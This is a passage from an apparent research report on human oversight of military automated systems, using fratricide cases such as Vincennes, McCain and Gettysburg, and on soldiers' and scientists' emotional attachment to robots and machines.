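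The crew can also stop Aegis physically. Paul Scharre's book *Army of None* describes hardware cutouts that disable power and prevent a launch. In one situation, Gettysburg's missile system could also block a shot the captain had ordered. According to Eyer, it automatically challenged the target before every shot and would not fire if it received a valid reply in Mode 5, the encrypted military form of IFF.

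### How the Army and the Navy used similar machines

In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) draws on more than 35 years as an Army psychologist working with air defense systems. An engineer at the main contractor told Hawley that the logic of Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where friendly and civilian aircraft also fly and misidentification is much more likely. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, its guidance was not to use the automatic mode.

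During the 1991 Gulf War, crews used the automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles, which came too fast for people to manage each step. Hawley, who warned about the mode in 1992 without effect, thinks the apparent success made the Army complacent. By 2002, official guidance had made the mode the default.

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three people. Hawley counts these as two of only 11 times that Patriot fired at targets it had classified as ballistic missiles.

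After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted an additional check before each shot. They left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that no missile could launch until someone made a launcher ready. Radar interference then produced a false missile track. The tactical director at the battalion's command post ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare. But the battalion's batteries were still in automatic mode, so the order in effect gave consent to fire, and the first available launcher fired at the F-18.

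An Army board recommended a reprimand because the director had not aborted the missile in flight. Hawley thought the reprimand was unwarranted because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

Requiring an operator's consent did not always help either. Kahn and colleagues report that in some of the 2003 incidents, Patriot was in semiautomatic mode and an operator confirmed an attack on a misidentified aircraft. They blame rote training and guidance that favored automatic operation. An operator who has learned to approve every prompt delays the attack slightly but adds very little judgment.

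The Navy gave people more of the work of identifying contacts. Several qualified sailors take part, and they can do it by hand even when Aegis is in an automatic mode. A 1991 Navy training manual quoted by Kahn and colleagues warns that IFF may be malfunctioning and advises sending as many aircraft as possible to look at a contact that doesn't reply. If there is no time for that, the manual tells crews to assume the contact is an enemy, which favors shooting even though the equipment may be at fault.

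Kahn and colleagues call the Army's approach a bias toward the system and the Navy's a bias toward the human. They make a good case that two organizations can run similar technology very differently, but the systems also differed. Crews can switch on the identification doctrines in the Navy's Aegis one at a time, whereas Hawley describes the automatic mode of the Army's Patriot as mostly all or nothing, with few points at which operators can influence it. Some of the Army's apparent trust in the machine may have come from Patriot's lack of intermediate settings.

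The comparison can't show which approach is safer, because there have been very few shootdowns and because Patriot crews in 2003 had to prepare for ballistic missiles, which leave people the least time to react. When Kahn and colleagues published in November 2024, the Navy's main counterexample was 36 years old. Another occurred the next month.

### USS Vincennes, 1988

On July 3, 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. Vincennes was one of the first ships with the Aegis combat system. It was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend.

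According to Kahn and colleagues, Aegis correctly showed a civilian aircraft climbing. The captain and crew had this data in front of them, but the crew reported a military aircraft descending as if to attack. The captain believed these reports and gave the order to fire.

The data was hard to use, however. The displays showed altitude as a number but not whether it was rising or falling, so an operator had to compare readings from different moments during a gun battle. *Machine Failing* (2024), an article on software and military accidents, lists Vincennes among the cases in which the way a system was developed set its users up to fail. Work blames cognitive overload and thinks better software for combining data might have prevented the shootdown.

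The Navy disciplined nobody, but it later funded a long research program on how teams in combat information centers make decisions under stress and on displays that might help them.

### USS John S. McCain, 2017

On August 21, 2017, the crew of the destroyer USS John S. McCain lost track of which of them was steering. The ship collided with an oil tanker near the Strait of Malacca, and ten sailors died.

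The Navy's report on the collision, published that November, describes a bridge where watchstanders could move control of the rudder and engines between touchscreen consoles. The captain saw that the helmsman was struggling to steer and control the speed at once, and ordered the crew to shift the speed controls to the next console. A watchstander accidentally shifted the steering too. The helmsman's wheel no longer had any effect, so the helmsman reported a loss of steering.

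The steering was working all along, but from the neighboring console. The screens showed which console had control, yet nobody on the bridge recognized what had happened. When the captain ordered the ship to slow down, the sailor at the neighboring console slowed only one of the two propeller shafts because the throttles were not linked. This helped turn the ship left, into the tanker's path. They collided about three minutes after the helmsman's report.

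The Navy initially blamed the crew and reported that the software had performed as it should. *Machine Failing* objects that this counts software as failing only when the code does not meet its written requirements. Software can meet all of them and still confuse its users. In one of its own reviews, the Navy criticized designers for adding automation without considering operators who were used to older equipment. The captain later pleaded guilty to dereliction of duty, and in 2019 the Navy announced that it would return to physical throttles on its destroyers.

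### USS Gettysburg, 2024

The cruiser USS Gettysburg had many advantages over Vincennes. The War Zone's *F/A-18F Shot Down By Friendly Cruiser* describes its Aegis combat system as one of the most modern in service, with networks and software that combine data from many sensors. Early on December 22, 2024, Gettysburg fired two missiles at American fighters returning to the carrier USS Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea.

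USS Gettysburg was directing air defense for a strike group with which it had operated on only seven of the previous 45 days, according to the Navy investigation quoted in The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports that a shortage of refueling ships had cut a planned ten-day exercise to two days. Gettysburg also took no part in planning that night's strikes on Yemen's Houthi forces, and sailors in its combat information center did not understand when or how the aircraft would return.

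Its equipment was unreliable too. Link 16, the network ships and aircraft use to share their positions, went down for about three hours that evening, and IFF had been failing intermittently. CAPSS, an Indian research institute, says the ship had known problems with both systems when it deployed, and with a third that shares radar data between units. Yet the watchstanders on duty did not know IFF was faulty. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the watch in the combat information center changed while the jets were returning, and that nobody had told the new operators about the fault.

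The Houthis had answered the American strikes with drones and missiles sooner than the crew expected. As the fighter jets approached, Gettysburg reduced its radar coverage so its helicopter could land safely, and a radar aircraft overhead was also having trouble. The ship's screens showed the jets as "unknown". According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), observers on the ship thought all friendly aircraft had already landed. The team concluded that the contacts were cruise missiles, and the captain decided to fire.

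The first missile destroyed an F/A-18F, whose crew ejected in time. The second passed one or two plane lengths behind another. Gettysburg also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

By then command by negation had failed as well. Someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain, the officer monitoring the fight for the strike group, gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* reports that the investigation also concluded the admiral should have stopped the shot at the second jet. The shots came about a minute apart, so someone would have had to understand the first almost at once. Command by negation lets a shot go ahead unless an officer stops it, so an officer who is still working out what is happening has in effect approved the next one.

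Eyer wrote about ten months before the Navy released its findings and relied on people familiar with parts of the event, so the account is unofficial. According to Eyer, one of Gettysburg's operators recognized a jet by its radar emissions and pressed a button to report it, but the message got stuck in the software, which also held up IFF replies and Link 16 position messages. Eyer adds that someone aboard the carrier announced on the air defense circuit that the jet was friendly, but not forcefully enough to get through.

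The official summary in U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributes the incident to too little training together, poor cohesion across the strike group and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, but omits the equipment. The Aviationist says that no mechanical failure contributed, yet the same article lists malfunctions in the ship's IFF and the overhead aircraft's radar. Officials told The War Zone and other reporters that the IFF problem affected surface ships across the fleet, and that the Navy had spent more than $55 million correcting deficiencies in Aegis. The equipment therefore seems to have been more than a minor factor.

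The investigation nevertheless held the captain responsible, calling the decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent" given everything the crew could have known. Air Force Times reports that the Navy relieved the captain in January 2025, while Eyer says that the captain was not fired but handed over command before the investigation ended. Penalties for others ranged from losing a watch qualification to procedures under military law, according to the Washington Examiner's *Avoidable mishaps during USS Harry S Truman deployment could have been 'catastrophic'*. The fleet commander, Vice Admiral George Wikoff, admitted that he had failed to assess how much risk had built up in the strike group.

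### Overtrust and its rivals

Vincennes is close to the opposite of overtrust, though people often cite such accidents as examples of it. The Aegis data were correct, but the crew believed something else. The 290 people killed might have lived if the crew had trusted the system more or found its data easier to read.

Overtrust does not explain the McCain collision well either. The helmsman reported within moments that the console was not steering the ship, but nobody understood which station had control. More suspicion of the equipment would not have helped them find out, and may have made a breakdown seem more likely than a wrong setting.

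The USS Gettysburg case is a better example of overtrust. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) reports that investigators criticized the crew for relying too heavily on the accuracy of the ship's technology. Air Force Times quotes the investigators as describing an "expectation and false belief" that Link 16 and IFF were working. However, the watchstanders could not adjust their trust to account for a fault that nobody had told them about.

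An example with invented numbers shows how much the hidden fault could matter. Suppose a watchstander starts out thinking there is a 20 percent chance that an unknown contact is a missile and an 80 percent chance that it is friendly. A missile never answers an IFF challenge. If the system misses only 2 percent of friendly replies, silence raises the chance of a missile to 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.80 × 0.02), or 93 percent. If it misses 30 percent, silence raises the chance only to 45 percent, although the screen looks the same.

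But knowing about the fault might not have been enough. If the watchstander believed all the friendly aircraft had landed, the starting figure could have been 80 percent instead of 20. Silence from the faulty system would then give 0.80 / (0.80 + 0.20 × 0.30), which is 93 percent again. Perfectly calibrated trust in IFF would not have corrected the mistake about which aircraft were still in the air. Gettysburg's crew had to get that information from the carrier or from a plan they had not helped to make.

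Another explanation traces the cause to design and purchasing years earlier. *Machine Failing* argues that the military usually develops software in a fixed sequence, from requirements through design to testing, so operators first try it when changes are expensive. As a result, screens can be confusing, and developers may not foresee how crews will use the system. In 1991, for example, a Patriot battery failed to stop a Scud that killed 28 soldiers in Saudi Arabia. The battery's timing became less accurate the longer its computer ran. Specialists had written a correction but gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to leave the computer on for so long.

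ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report by an American advocacy group, similarly argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a system is in service. The evidence from Gettysburg only partly supports this. Faulty software had reached the whole surface fleet, as the design explanation would predict, but the Navy and its contractors corrected it after the shootdown. They could presumably have done much of that work earlier if someone had treated the crews' trouble with IFF as urgent.

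Social scientists also disagree about whether any organization could prevent such accidents. According to normal accident theory, some systems are so complex and tightly connected that accidents are inevitable. Small errors spread too fast for anyone but a central authority to contain, yet only people on the spot understand the system well enough to fix them. Researchers who study high-reliability organizations reply that some groups, including the crews of American aircraft carriers, manage this problem through experience and a habit of deferring to whoever knows most.

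Command by negation is meant to combine local action with central control, but it needs somebody at the center who knows enough to object. On the night of the shootdown, people in several places knew the jets were friendly, including the aircrew flying them. The investigation found that watchstanders across the group had enough information and time to prevent the shootdown. This is easier to conclude in hindsight, because investigators can compare all the reports. But the second jet was at risk after people had begun saying on the radio that something was wrong, so the finding doesn't depend on hindsight alone.

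### A machine that warns the captain

A sailor who provides forceful backup has to notice a problem, see that it conflicts with what the captain is about to do, and get the captain's attention. Software could have done some of this in each of the accidents.

The McCain is the easiest case because the ship's control system recorded which console had the steering. When a helmsman turns a wheel that is not in control, a program could announce loudly that the steering is at the next station. It would not need artificial intelligence or any understanding of the captain's aims.

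A warning aboard Vincennes would have been only slightly harder. Aegis had the airliner's altitude, so a program could have calculated that the aircraft was climbing and displayed this beside the contact. To object as a sailor would, the program would also have had to detect that people in the room were saying the opposite, which software could not do in 1988. Current speech recognition could pick the word "descending" out of an officer's report and compare it with the radar data, although a combat information center under attack is noisy, with several conversations going on at once.

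The Gettysburg case is much harder, because a warning program that used IFF and Link 16 would have had the same gaps in its information as the crew. The ship already had a machine that could block a shot at a friendly aircraft, but it depended on the IFF reply, which never registered. Hawley describes the general difficulty in *Army of None*: "The machine doesn't know it's making a mistake." A useful second opinion would need other evidence, such as the carrier's list of aircraft that had not yet landed, or the contact's flight path, which was that of a jet about to land. Someone would also have to get this information to the cruiser on a night when its data link kept failing.

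A more modest program could have monitored the IFF equipment instead of the aircraft. If aircraft already identified as friendly kept dropping out of IFF, the program could have warned the crew that a missing response was no longer good evidence of an enemy. It could have repeated the warning to each new watch, so that the crew did not have to rely on a tired sailor remembering it at the handover.

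A machine's warning can fail to reach the captain, even though a program isn't afraid of the captain and can repeat itself indefinitely. In Eyer's account, the operator sent a warning by pressing a button, just as software would, and it was lost inside the computer. Speaking up might have worked. Loud warnings can also fail. Kahn and colleagues discuss Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its crew stalled the aircraft. A stall warning sounded in the cockpit, but so many other alerts came with it that the pilots did not grasp what was happening.

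False warnings would make this problem worse. Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 intended shots are at friendly aircraft, and that a program warns about nine of those 10 but also about 5 percent of the 990 shots at real enemies. Only nine of its roughly 59 warnings, or 15 percent, would be right. If each warning delayed a shot by ten seconds while a cruise missile was closing in, a captain would soon have good reason to ignore the program or switch it off. A sailor who was wrong that often would lose credibility too, but the captain could ask the sailor why a particular contact looked different.

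The program could also give reasons, ideally ones the captain can confirm independently. For example, a captain might be able to check "two aircraft have not landed" within seconds. If the program reported only a 70 percent chance that the target was friendly, the captain would have to decide how far to trust another number.

The Navy can take away the watch qualification of a sailor who should have spoken up, and the other sailors in the room can carry on. If a software fault stopped a warning program from giving a warning, every ship that used the program would probably have the same fault. Commanders would then have to choose between withdrawing it from the whole fleet and telling every crew, at every change of watch, not to assume that no warning means no danger.

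## How people become attached to machines

Soldiers have grieved over some machines and given them names, ranks and medals, though few sailors would miss a faulty warning program if the Navy withdrew it from its ships. Most of the evidence of such attachment comes from bomb-disposal teams on land. They send a small robot toward a suspected bomb, which sometimes goes off, so that nobody has to walk up to it.

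### What bomb-disposal teams said about their robots

For the doctoral dissertation *The Quiet Professional*, Carpenter (2013) interviewed 23 American bomb-disposal personnel aged 22 to 49, all but one of them men. Fifteen were in the Army, five in the Air Force, two in the Navy and one in the Marine Corps. Each answered a questionnaire and then talked for about 40 minutes, in a coffee shop or over Skype. Carpenter looked for recurring themes in the transcripts, compared interpretations with a colleague, and had two serving bomb-disposal personnel check the findings.

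People steered these robots remotely, and Carpenter excluded anyone who had worked only with drones or fully autonomous robots. The findings therefore apply better to a remotely controlled boat than to an autonomous vessel like Seahawk.

When Carpenter asked participants to define a robot, every one used a word such as "tool", "machine" or "device". Many then talked differently about their own robots. David, a 22-year-old Army sergeant (all the names are pseudonyms), described the robot as an extension of "my hands". Wade compared one to a dog and called it Fido, because the team kept it clean, charged its batteries and stored it safely. Brady's team named theirs Elly, and Brady would coax it with "C'mon honey" while using it to take a bomb apart.

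When a bomb destroyed a robot, Jed, a senior chief in the Navy, was angry that somebody had blown it up and worried that the team was now closer to having to get out of the truck. Jed also felt some melancholy, and relief that the bomb had hit the robot and not a person. Jed called the robot "just a machine, a tool" and, moments later, "Poor little fella". Ben, in the Air Force, also felt a loss, though nothing close to the loss of a friend. After a bomb blew up a friend's robot, a sign appeared on Ben's base with the friend's name and the words "Why did you kill me?"

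Carpenter calls this mixture the Robot Accommodation Dilemma. Operators know the robot is a machine, but they have no settled way to treat a machine that does a teammate's job.

The participants said that danger to a robot did not affect their decisions. One explained that teams use robots because "they're expendable". Brady answered "yes and no". Brady would always send a robot rather than a person, but after four months with one robot did not look forward to learning the habits of another. Choosing between a robot and a human life is easy, so Brady's answer is weak evidence of how an operator would choose between a favorite robot and a spare.

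Interviews are a good way to learn how people talk about robots and what they remember feeling. They can't show how common those feelings are, particularly since Carpenter found many participants through other participants. They also can't rule out that attachment affected people's work. Someone who waited an extra ten minutes before risking a favorite robot might not have noticed the delay, or might not have wanted to admit it in a profession whose members pride themselves on setting feelings aside. Carpenter could not watch the teams at work to check. In Armstrong's *Emotional attachment to robots could affect outcome on battlefield*, a university news article, Carpenter says that emotional attachment "will affect your decision-making", but this is a prediction that the interviews did not test.

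The humor is also hard to interpret. Carpenter warns that people may call a robot "he" just for convenience. But joking also lets people express real affection without embarrassment.

### Where attachment comes from

A robot that takes its operator's place beside a bomb may save the operator's life. Wade looked after Fido partly because if something happened to the robot, "it was your turn". But a bomb suit protects its wearer too, and participants did not use such human language about their other everyday tools. Dependence could also produce the opposite feeling when a robot worked badly. Aaron, in the Army, mostly felt anger and frustration toward robots, which would lose radio contact or start spinning in circles. *Requiem for a War Robot* (González, 2022) quotes a Marine whose team had a robot that kept driving into ditches beside suspected bombs. The team eventually drove it over a bomb's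 pressure plate on purpose.

Long familiarity also seems to matter. Carpenter found that teams were more likely to name a robot and give it lifelike traits if they had spent a lot of time with it. But familiarity also gives operators a practical reason to keep a robot, which can look like attachment. Brady knew which controls were loose and which were tight, and would have had to learn this again on a new machine. Offering operators an exact copy could help distinguish the two motives, since someone who only wanted to avoid relearning would accept it. Brady probably would have accepted, having said that losing a specific robot would not cause much sadness because the team had extras.

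Familiarity is also hard to separate from good performance. A robot that stays with a team for a year has not been destroyed or broken beyond repair, so the robots people know best tend to be the ones that have performed well.

Movement that looks purposeful encourages people to anthropomorphize machines, attributing human traits such as intentions or feelings to them. Jed said that a robot is unlike a hammer or a wrench because it moves "on its own or seemingly on its own". *Bots on The Ground* (Garreau, 2007), a Washington Post article, gives an example from a test range in Arizona, where a robot shaped like a stick insect cleared mines by stepping on them, losing a leg each time. It was dragging itself along on its last leg when the Army colonel in charge stopped the test and called it inhumane.

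The colonel did not need this robot for protection and, as far as the story goes, had no long history with it, so its movement probably explains most of the reaction. However, the story comes from the robot's designer, who was annoyed or at least puzzled by the interruption. It also describes pity, which is not quite attachment, and the colonel might have felt the same about any machine crawling across the sand.

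*How humans bond with robot colleagues* (Gorvett, 2018) describes an experiment at the University of Duisburg-Essen in which volunteers lay in a brain scanner and watched people hug or hurt a human, a robot and an object. The same brain areas were active when the volunteers saw the robot mistreated as when they saw the human mistreated, although they felt less bad for the robot. The psychologist Lasana Harris told Gorvett that people more readily anthropomorphize things that behave unpredictably or seem to move by themselves. This may be why one operator can become fond of a robot's quirks while another comes to hate a robot as if it were being obnoxious on purpose.

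It is harder to show that names cause attachment. Teams tended to name the robots they used most, so the affection may have come first. Jed recalled that a young team full of pranksters named its robots, while an older team never got around to it. Peter McClure, who studies names at the University of Nottingham, told Gorvett that people have also long named large and treacherous machines to feel some control over them. A mechanical crossbow at Windsor Castle, for example, was called Lady Gunnilda. To isolate the effect of a name, researchers would have to name a randomly chosen group of robots and leave the others with serial numbers.

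None of these bomb-disposal robots needed a voice to win people's affection, though a voice can have a strong effect of its own.

Control can make a machine feel like part of the operator. Simon, a Marine, said people could tell who was driving a robot from how it behaved. In 2007 Garreau described how Greg Harbin, an Air Force captain, was flying a Predator drone over Bosnia from a desk in Hungary when its engine failed. As the ground came up on the screen, Harbin felt under his desk chair for the ejection lever. Garreau takes this as a sign of a tight bond with the machine, but Harbin was a trained fighter pilot, so habit would explain it just as well.

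If a robot feels like part of its operator, losing it should feel more like an injury or a personal failure than like the death of a friend. Armstrong reports that some operators felt a robot's technical faults reflected badly on them. The feeling that a machine is part of oneself should weaken as machines become more autonomous, because a person who only sets a vessel's waypoints no longer moves its rudder. But a more autonomous vessel also does more things that look purposeful, such as turning away from a tanker unprompted, which could strengthen attachment. Which effect is stronger may depend on whether operators can see the vessel turn or only watch a symbol move across a screen.

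Finally, groups develop rituals around their machines. Orlando Nieves, an Army bomb-disposal sergeant, told Garreau about a robot called Frankenstein, built from parts of other robots. The team promoted it to private first class and gave it a bomb-disposal badge, an honor the members took seriously. Nieves said that the robot "did feel like family". A newcomer to such a team would learn to treat Frankenstein as a member before working with it.

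Rituals such as naming a robot may do more for a team's morale than for its attachment to the machine. Connor's team slept in a truck five or six nights a week with the robot in the aisle, and named it Danielle so that the junior soldier would have a woman to cuddle with. When Danielle blew up, Connor said, "obviously she needed to be replaced". The team carried on the joke with its later robots, voting on their names. Connor described all this as a way to keep up morale.

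People also hold rituals for machines that do safe jobs. In 2017, staff at the Canadian Broadcasting Corporation held a retirement party, with cake and balloons, for five mail robots that had bumped into them in the hallways for 25 years.

### Tracing the funerals and medals

The best-known robot funeral is Boomer's. In González's account, soldiers and Marines gathered around an open grave at Camp Taji, north of Baghdad, in 114-degree heat. A bugle played "Taps", a soldier fired a 21-gun salute, and the robot received a Bronze Star and a Purple Heart. Gorvett's shorter account, published four years earlier, also dates the events to 2013.

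The story seems to go back to a Reddit discussion in September 2013. Slate's *Are Soldiers Too Emotionally Attached to Military Robots?* (2013) reported that week that one veteran had mourned a robot named Boomer and that another had replied by describing a burial. The second comment, quoted in IEEE Spectrum, is about a MARCbot, a small scout robot that looks like a toy truck. The commenter does not name the robot, says that "some of the grunts I worked with" gave it medals and buried it at Taji, and does not mention being there.

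Later writers therefore appear to have merged two robots into one. They probably also mistook the year of the discussion for the year of the funeral, since American troops had withdrawn from Iraq at the end of 2011. Some soldiers may well have buried a robot at Taji, but the only evidence is one anonymous comment.

An earlier mention of a robot funeral is no easier to check. According to the Oklahoma Gazette, Peter Singer, who had written a book about military robots, told LiveScience that several units had given their robots promotions, Purple Hearts and even a military funeral. A forum post called *Robots, Psychology, and War* (2009) quotes nearly the same words. Neither version identifies the unit that held the funeral. Carpenter also mentioned robot funerals to Armstrong, but the dissertation's account of how participants regarded their robots does not quote anyone describing one.

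The story of Scooby-Doo is better supported. Colin Angle, the head of iRobot, which made the robot, was apparently the first to tell it publicly. As Reuters reported in the NZ Herald in 2006, Angle told a conference that soldiers had grieved when a bomb destroyed Scooby-Doo after 35 successful missions. Angle had a commercial interest in the story because his company sold robots, and he hoped that civilians would one day feel the same about them. But Ted Bogosh, a Marine who ran the repair shop near Baghdad, later gave Garreau a first-hand account. A technician brought in the remains in a small box. The largest piece was the camera head, with the robot's record painted on its side. The technician was upset and did not want a new robot. A later version in the Oklahoma Gazette added that the soldier had tears in their eyes.

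Sergeant Michael Maxson told Garreau that troops in the 737th Ordnance Company promoted their robot, Sgt. Talon, to staff sergeant and gave it three "purple hearts". These honors were unofficial. Macmillan's *The Hurt Blocker* (2010) reports that many destroyed robots returned from Iraq draped in American flags, with letters from the soldiers who had worked with them.

### Underwater vehicles and ships

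Scientists have mourned at least one machine lost at sea. The Autonomous Benthic Explorer (ABE) was an uncrewed underwater vehicle that the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution (WHOI), an American research center, had used since 1995. Its inventors had painted the registry number of the Starship Enterprise on its hull, according to WHOI's *Adieu to ABE*. In March 2010, WHOI lost contact with ABE off Chile at the start of its 222nd dive, probably because one of the glass spheres that kept it buoyant had imploded. WHOI's *A Throwback to ABE* says that some scientists mourned it and that The New York Times and *Nature* ran obituaries.

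After the robot ABE was lost, Chris German, a chief scientist on the expedition, spoke of "fond memories" in WHOI's *Pioneering Deep-Sea Robot Lost at Sea* (2010). In terms few people would use to announce a colleague's death, he also found it fitting that ABE was lost on the job and that the seafloor, as it slid beneath South America, would recycle it.

Four years later, WHOI lost Nereus, a vehicle that could dive almost 11,000 meters, when it apparently imploded in the Kermadec Trench off New Zealand. *Imploding sub a 'tragic loss'* (2014) reports that the film director and ocean explorer James Cameron wrote on WHOI's Facebook page, "I feel like I've lost a friend." WHOI's science editor called the loss a "body blow" in *Remote-controlled research sub lost in Pacific* (2014). WHOI was more restrained in its official statement, *Robotic Deep-sea Vehicle Lost on Dive to 6-Mile Depth* (2014),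 and expressed relief that nobody had been hurt.

The loss of Nereus upset people and set back research. The vehicle was one of a kind, it was lost 30 days into a 40-day expedition, and scientists had planned to take it to the Mariana Trench that November. Disappointment about the research could explain much of the distress. It explains the reaction to ABE's loss less well, because ABE had already retired and WHOI had brought it back for one more expedition while its successor, Sentry, was busy elsewhere. ABE's obituaries are better evidence of affection for a particular machine, or at least of respect for its place in the history of ocean science.

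People use the same phrases to mourn a Mars rover as they do to mourn a relative, so their words are a poor measure of how much they grieve. *Death of a Robot* describes an experiment in which participants read anonymized Twitter messages of mourning for people, animals, robots and other objects, and guessed what each was about. They thought most of the messages were about humans.

Sailors' attachment to ships is much older. González notes that troops of several nations talked about ships as if they were people throughout the twentieth century. Some of the same causes apply, since sailors depend on a ship for their lives and learn its quirks over years. But a ship is also their home, and their memories of it are mostly memories of the people aboard. When a ship sinks, its crew is in danger too. *A Requiem for ABE*, written by ocean scientists for Deep Sea News, expresses sadness at losing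 the vehicle but ranks the loss of equipment below the loss of ships and human life.

Nobody sleeps or eats aboard an uncrewed vessel, so it can't acquire the associations that come from living on a ship. The sailors who maintain and launch it might still grow fond of it, as bomb-disposal teams did of their robots, especially if the same few people always handle the same boat. But they wouldn't necessarily regard it as a shipmate, since sailors have loved ships for centuries without counting them as crew.

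### When the machine talks

People can become attached to talking machines that don't protect anyone from danger. Jibo was a small home robot that spoke with its owners. When its maker's business collapsed, the robot announced to owners that its servers would shut down. One owner told the Taipei Times (2019), "My heart broke", and compared Jibo to a husband's annoying dog that she realized she had always loved.

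Current chatbots are far better at conversation than Jibo was, and people may come to rely on them emotionally. Loneliness already draws some people to machines that can't talk. Gorvett mentions a retired professor who lived alone and thought of a robot vacuum cleaner as a companion. A chatbot might ease such loneliness, or deepen it by taking up time the user would otherwise spend with other people. Heavy use would not by itself show which, because loneliness may lead people to use chatbots more.

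Deeper loneliness would be a particular worry on a ship, where people spend months away from their families and a night watch can be dull. Connor's team dealt with loneliness by joking with each other about a silent robot. A sailor who talks to a program through the night may have less reason to talk to anyone else on watch. But sailors live in close quarters, and their duties force them to deal with one another.

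Conversation also changes what people become attached to. The technician with Scooby-Doo's remains wanted that particular robot back, but people who talk with a program can become attached to its manner, which an update can take away without destroying anything. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT with GPT-5, and so many users complained that the company soon restored the older model for paying customers. The users who complained missed the way GPT-4o talked, a manner it had also used with millions of other people. A navy that updated a talking watch assistant might upset a crew in the same way, even if the new version gave better advice.

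An operator has to imagine any affection from a silent robot, but a chatbot can produce affectionate messages, such as a question about how the operator slept or a statement that it enjoyed the conversation.

### Loyalty in one direction

Attachment makes people sad to lose a machine, while loyalty would make them accept trouble or risk for its sake. Most of what the bomb-disposal teams did for their robots, such as washing them and taping their tracks back on, also kept useful equipment working. The technician who did not want a replacement for Scooby-Doo came closer to loyalty, because a new robot would have been more useful than a box of parts. But the teams still sent robots toward bombs because the robots were not people. Jed was sorry to lose one but glad the bomb had hit it instead of the team, and he did not feel he had betrayed it.

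Carpenter describes the relationship as one-way, since these robots could not return social signals on purpose. That alone doesn't rule out human loyalty, since people are loyal to dead friends and old ships without expecting anything back. Among shipmates, however, loyalty is mutual. A sailor who goes into a flooding compartment for somebody else knows that others would do the same for them, and a crew would work much less well without that assurance.

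Jed said that a robot had "given its life". When a person does this, it is a gift because they go forward despite wanting to live. An operator steered the robot forward, and nobody has shown that it had anything it wanted to keep.

A chatbot's assurance that it will stand by the crew is weak evidence of loyalty. Language models learn from human writing, which is full of such promises, and the program gives up nothing by making one. Actions would be stronger evidence, but they raise the same problem. If engineers programmed an uncrewed boat to put itself between a torpedo and a destroyer, it would do so for any ship on its list of friendly vessels, and the navy would bear the cost of losing it. As in the Gulf of Oman rescue, any loyalty would belong to the people behind the boat, who decided that the destroyer's crew was worth more than the boat.

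## What attachment does to decisions about risking a machine

A commander who is too fond of a boat could hold it back and have people do the dangerous job, or send people into danger to recover it. The bomb-disposal operators Carpenter interviewed said danger to a robot did not affect their decisions, but experiments can show what people actually do.

### A robot with a back story

The most direct test so far comes from the US Air Force Academy. In *Band of brothers and bolts*, Wen, Stewart and colleagues (2018) asked whether empathy for a robot is a passing feeling or changes how people act. Earlier experimenters had measured empathy once, at the end of a session. Wen's team tracked participants' decisions over time as they carried out tasks with a robot companion in TEAMMATE, a game-like simulation the team had built.

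Some participants worked with a robot that the researchers had personified, and others with one they had not. In a talk at MIT, *Band of Brothers…and Bolts*, Wen attributed the change in people's decisions to a back story that made them empathize with the robot.

People with the personified robot were 12 percent less likely to risk its destruction, according to the University of South Australia (2019), where one of the researchers works. They were also more sensitive to the robot's health, and they did more of the work themselves and took more personal risks to spare it. Participants who used their robot little or not at all achieved about as much overall as those who used it more.

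Wen and colleagues concluded that empathy may affect people's ability to fulfill a mission, which seems to conflict with that last result. Both could be right if extra effort made up for the effect of empathy. A game's score does not fall when players tire themselves out, but a crew that took over an uncrewed boat's share of a minefield might clear the same channel while putting sailors in danger.

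The 12 percent figure is hard to interpret. If people with the plain robot endangered it on 50 of 100 occasions, "12 percent less likely" could mean 44 occasions or 38. The university does not specify which, or how many people took part, and Wen and colleagues called their results preliminary. Participants who took a personal risk in the simulation were also in no real danger. On the other hand, they had only just encountered the robot, and people tend to feel more empathy for a physical robot than for a simulated one. An operator who had worked with one boat for six months might be much more attached to it, but would also risk their own life by taking its place.

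Other experiments support the idea that a machine's story or behavior can make people do more for it. In *Robot Vulnerability and the Elicitation of User Empathy*, Frederiksen, Fischer and Matarić (2024) showed 220 people online a robot that became steadily worse at a shopping task. The robot told a funny, sad or neutral story, and the researchers repeatedly asked participants whether they would help it. The sad story made participants more willing to help, as did past experience with robots, which suggests that sailors may not stop caring about machines once the novelty wears off.

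Popular Science's *Researchers tortured robots to test the limits of human empathy* describes an experiment at Radboud University in the Netherlands that tested whether people would accept a small inconvenience to spare a robot, rather than just say they would help. Participants could either shake a robot or do a boring task. Most were happy to shake a silent robot, but when it made pitiful sounds they chose the boring task. As in Wen's simulation, people took on extra work for the robot's sake.

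Attachment can also help a team. The University of Michigan's *Humans and robots* reports an experiment with 57 teams, each with two people and two robots. Teams did better when their human members were strongly attached to the robots. The researchers varied whether people identified with a robot, the whole team or both, but they did not directly control attachment, so success may have made some teams fonder of their robots. The job was to move water bottles, so nobody had to choose between a robot's safety and a person's. In *Work with a robot to create a stronger team, a study says* (World Economic Forum, 2019), Lionel Robert, one of the researchers, said the results might not apply to software agents without bodies.

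The Michigan and Air Force Academy results are compatible. Someone who likes a robot may look after it and try harder to work well with it, which is useful except when the mission requires destroying the robot.

### Why people hesitate to harm a robot

Wen and colleagues' companion paper, *He who hesitates is lost (...in thoughts over a robot)* (2018), refers in its title to hesitation, which researchers have long treated as a sign of empathy. They tell someone to hit a robot or switch it off and time how long the person takes to comply. A commander might likewise infer empathy when an officer waits 20 seconds before ordering a boat into a minefield.

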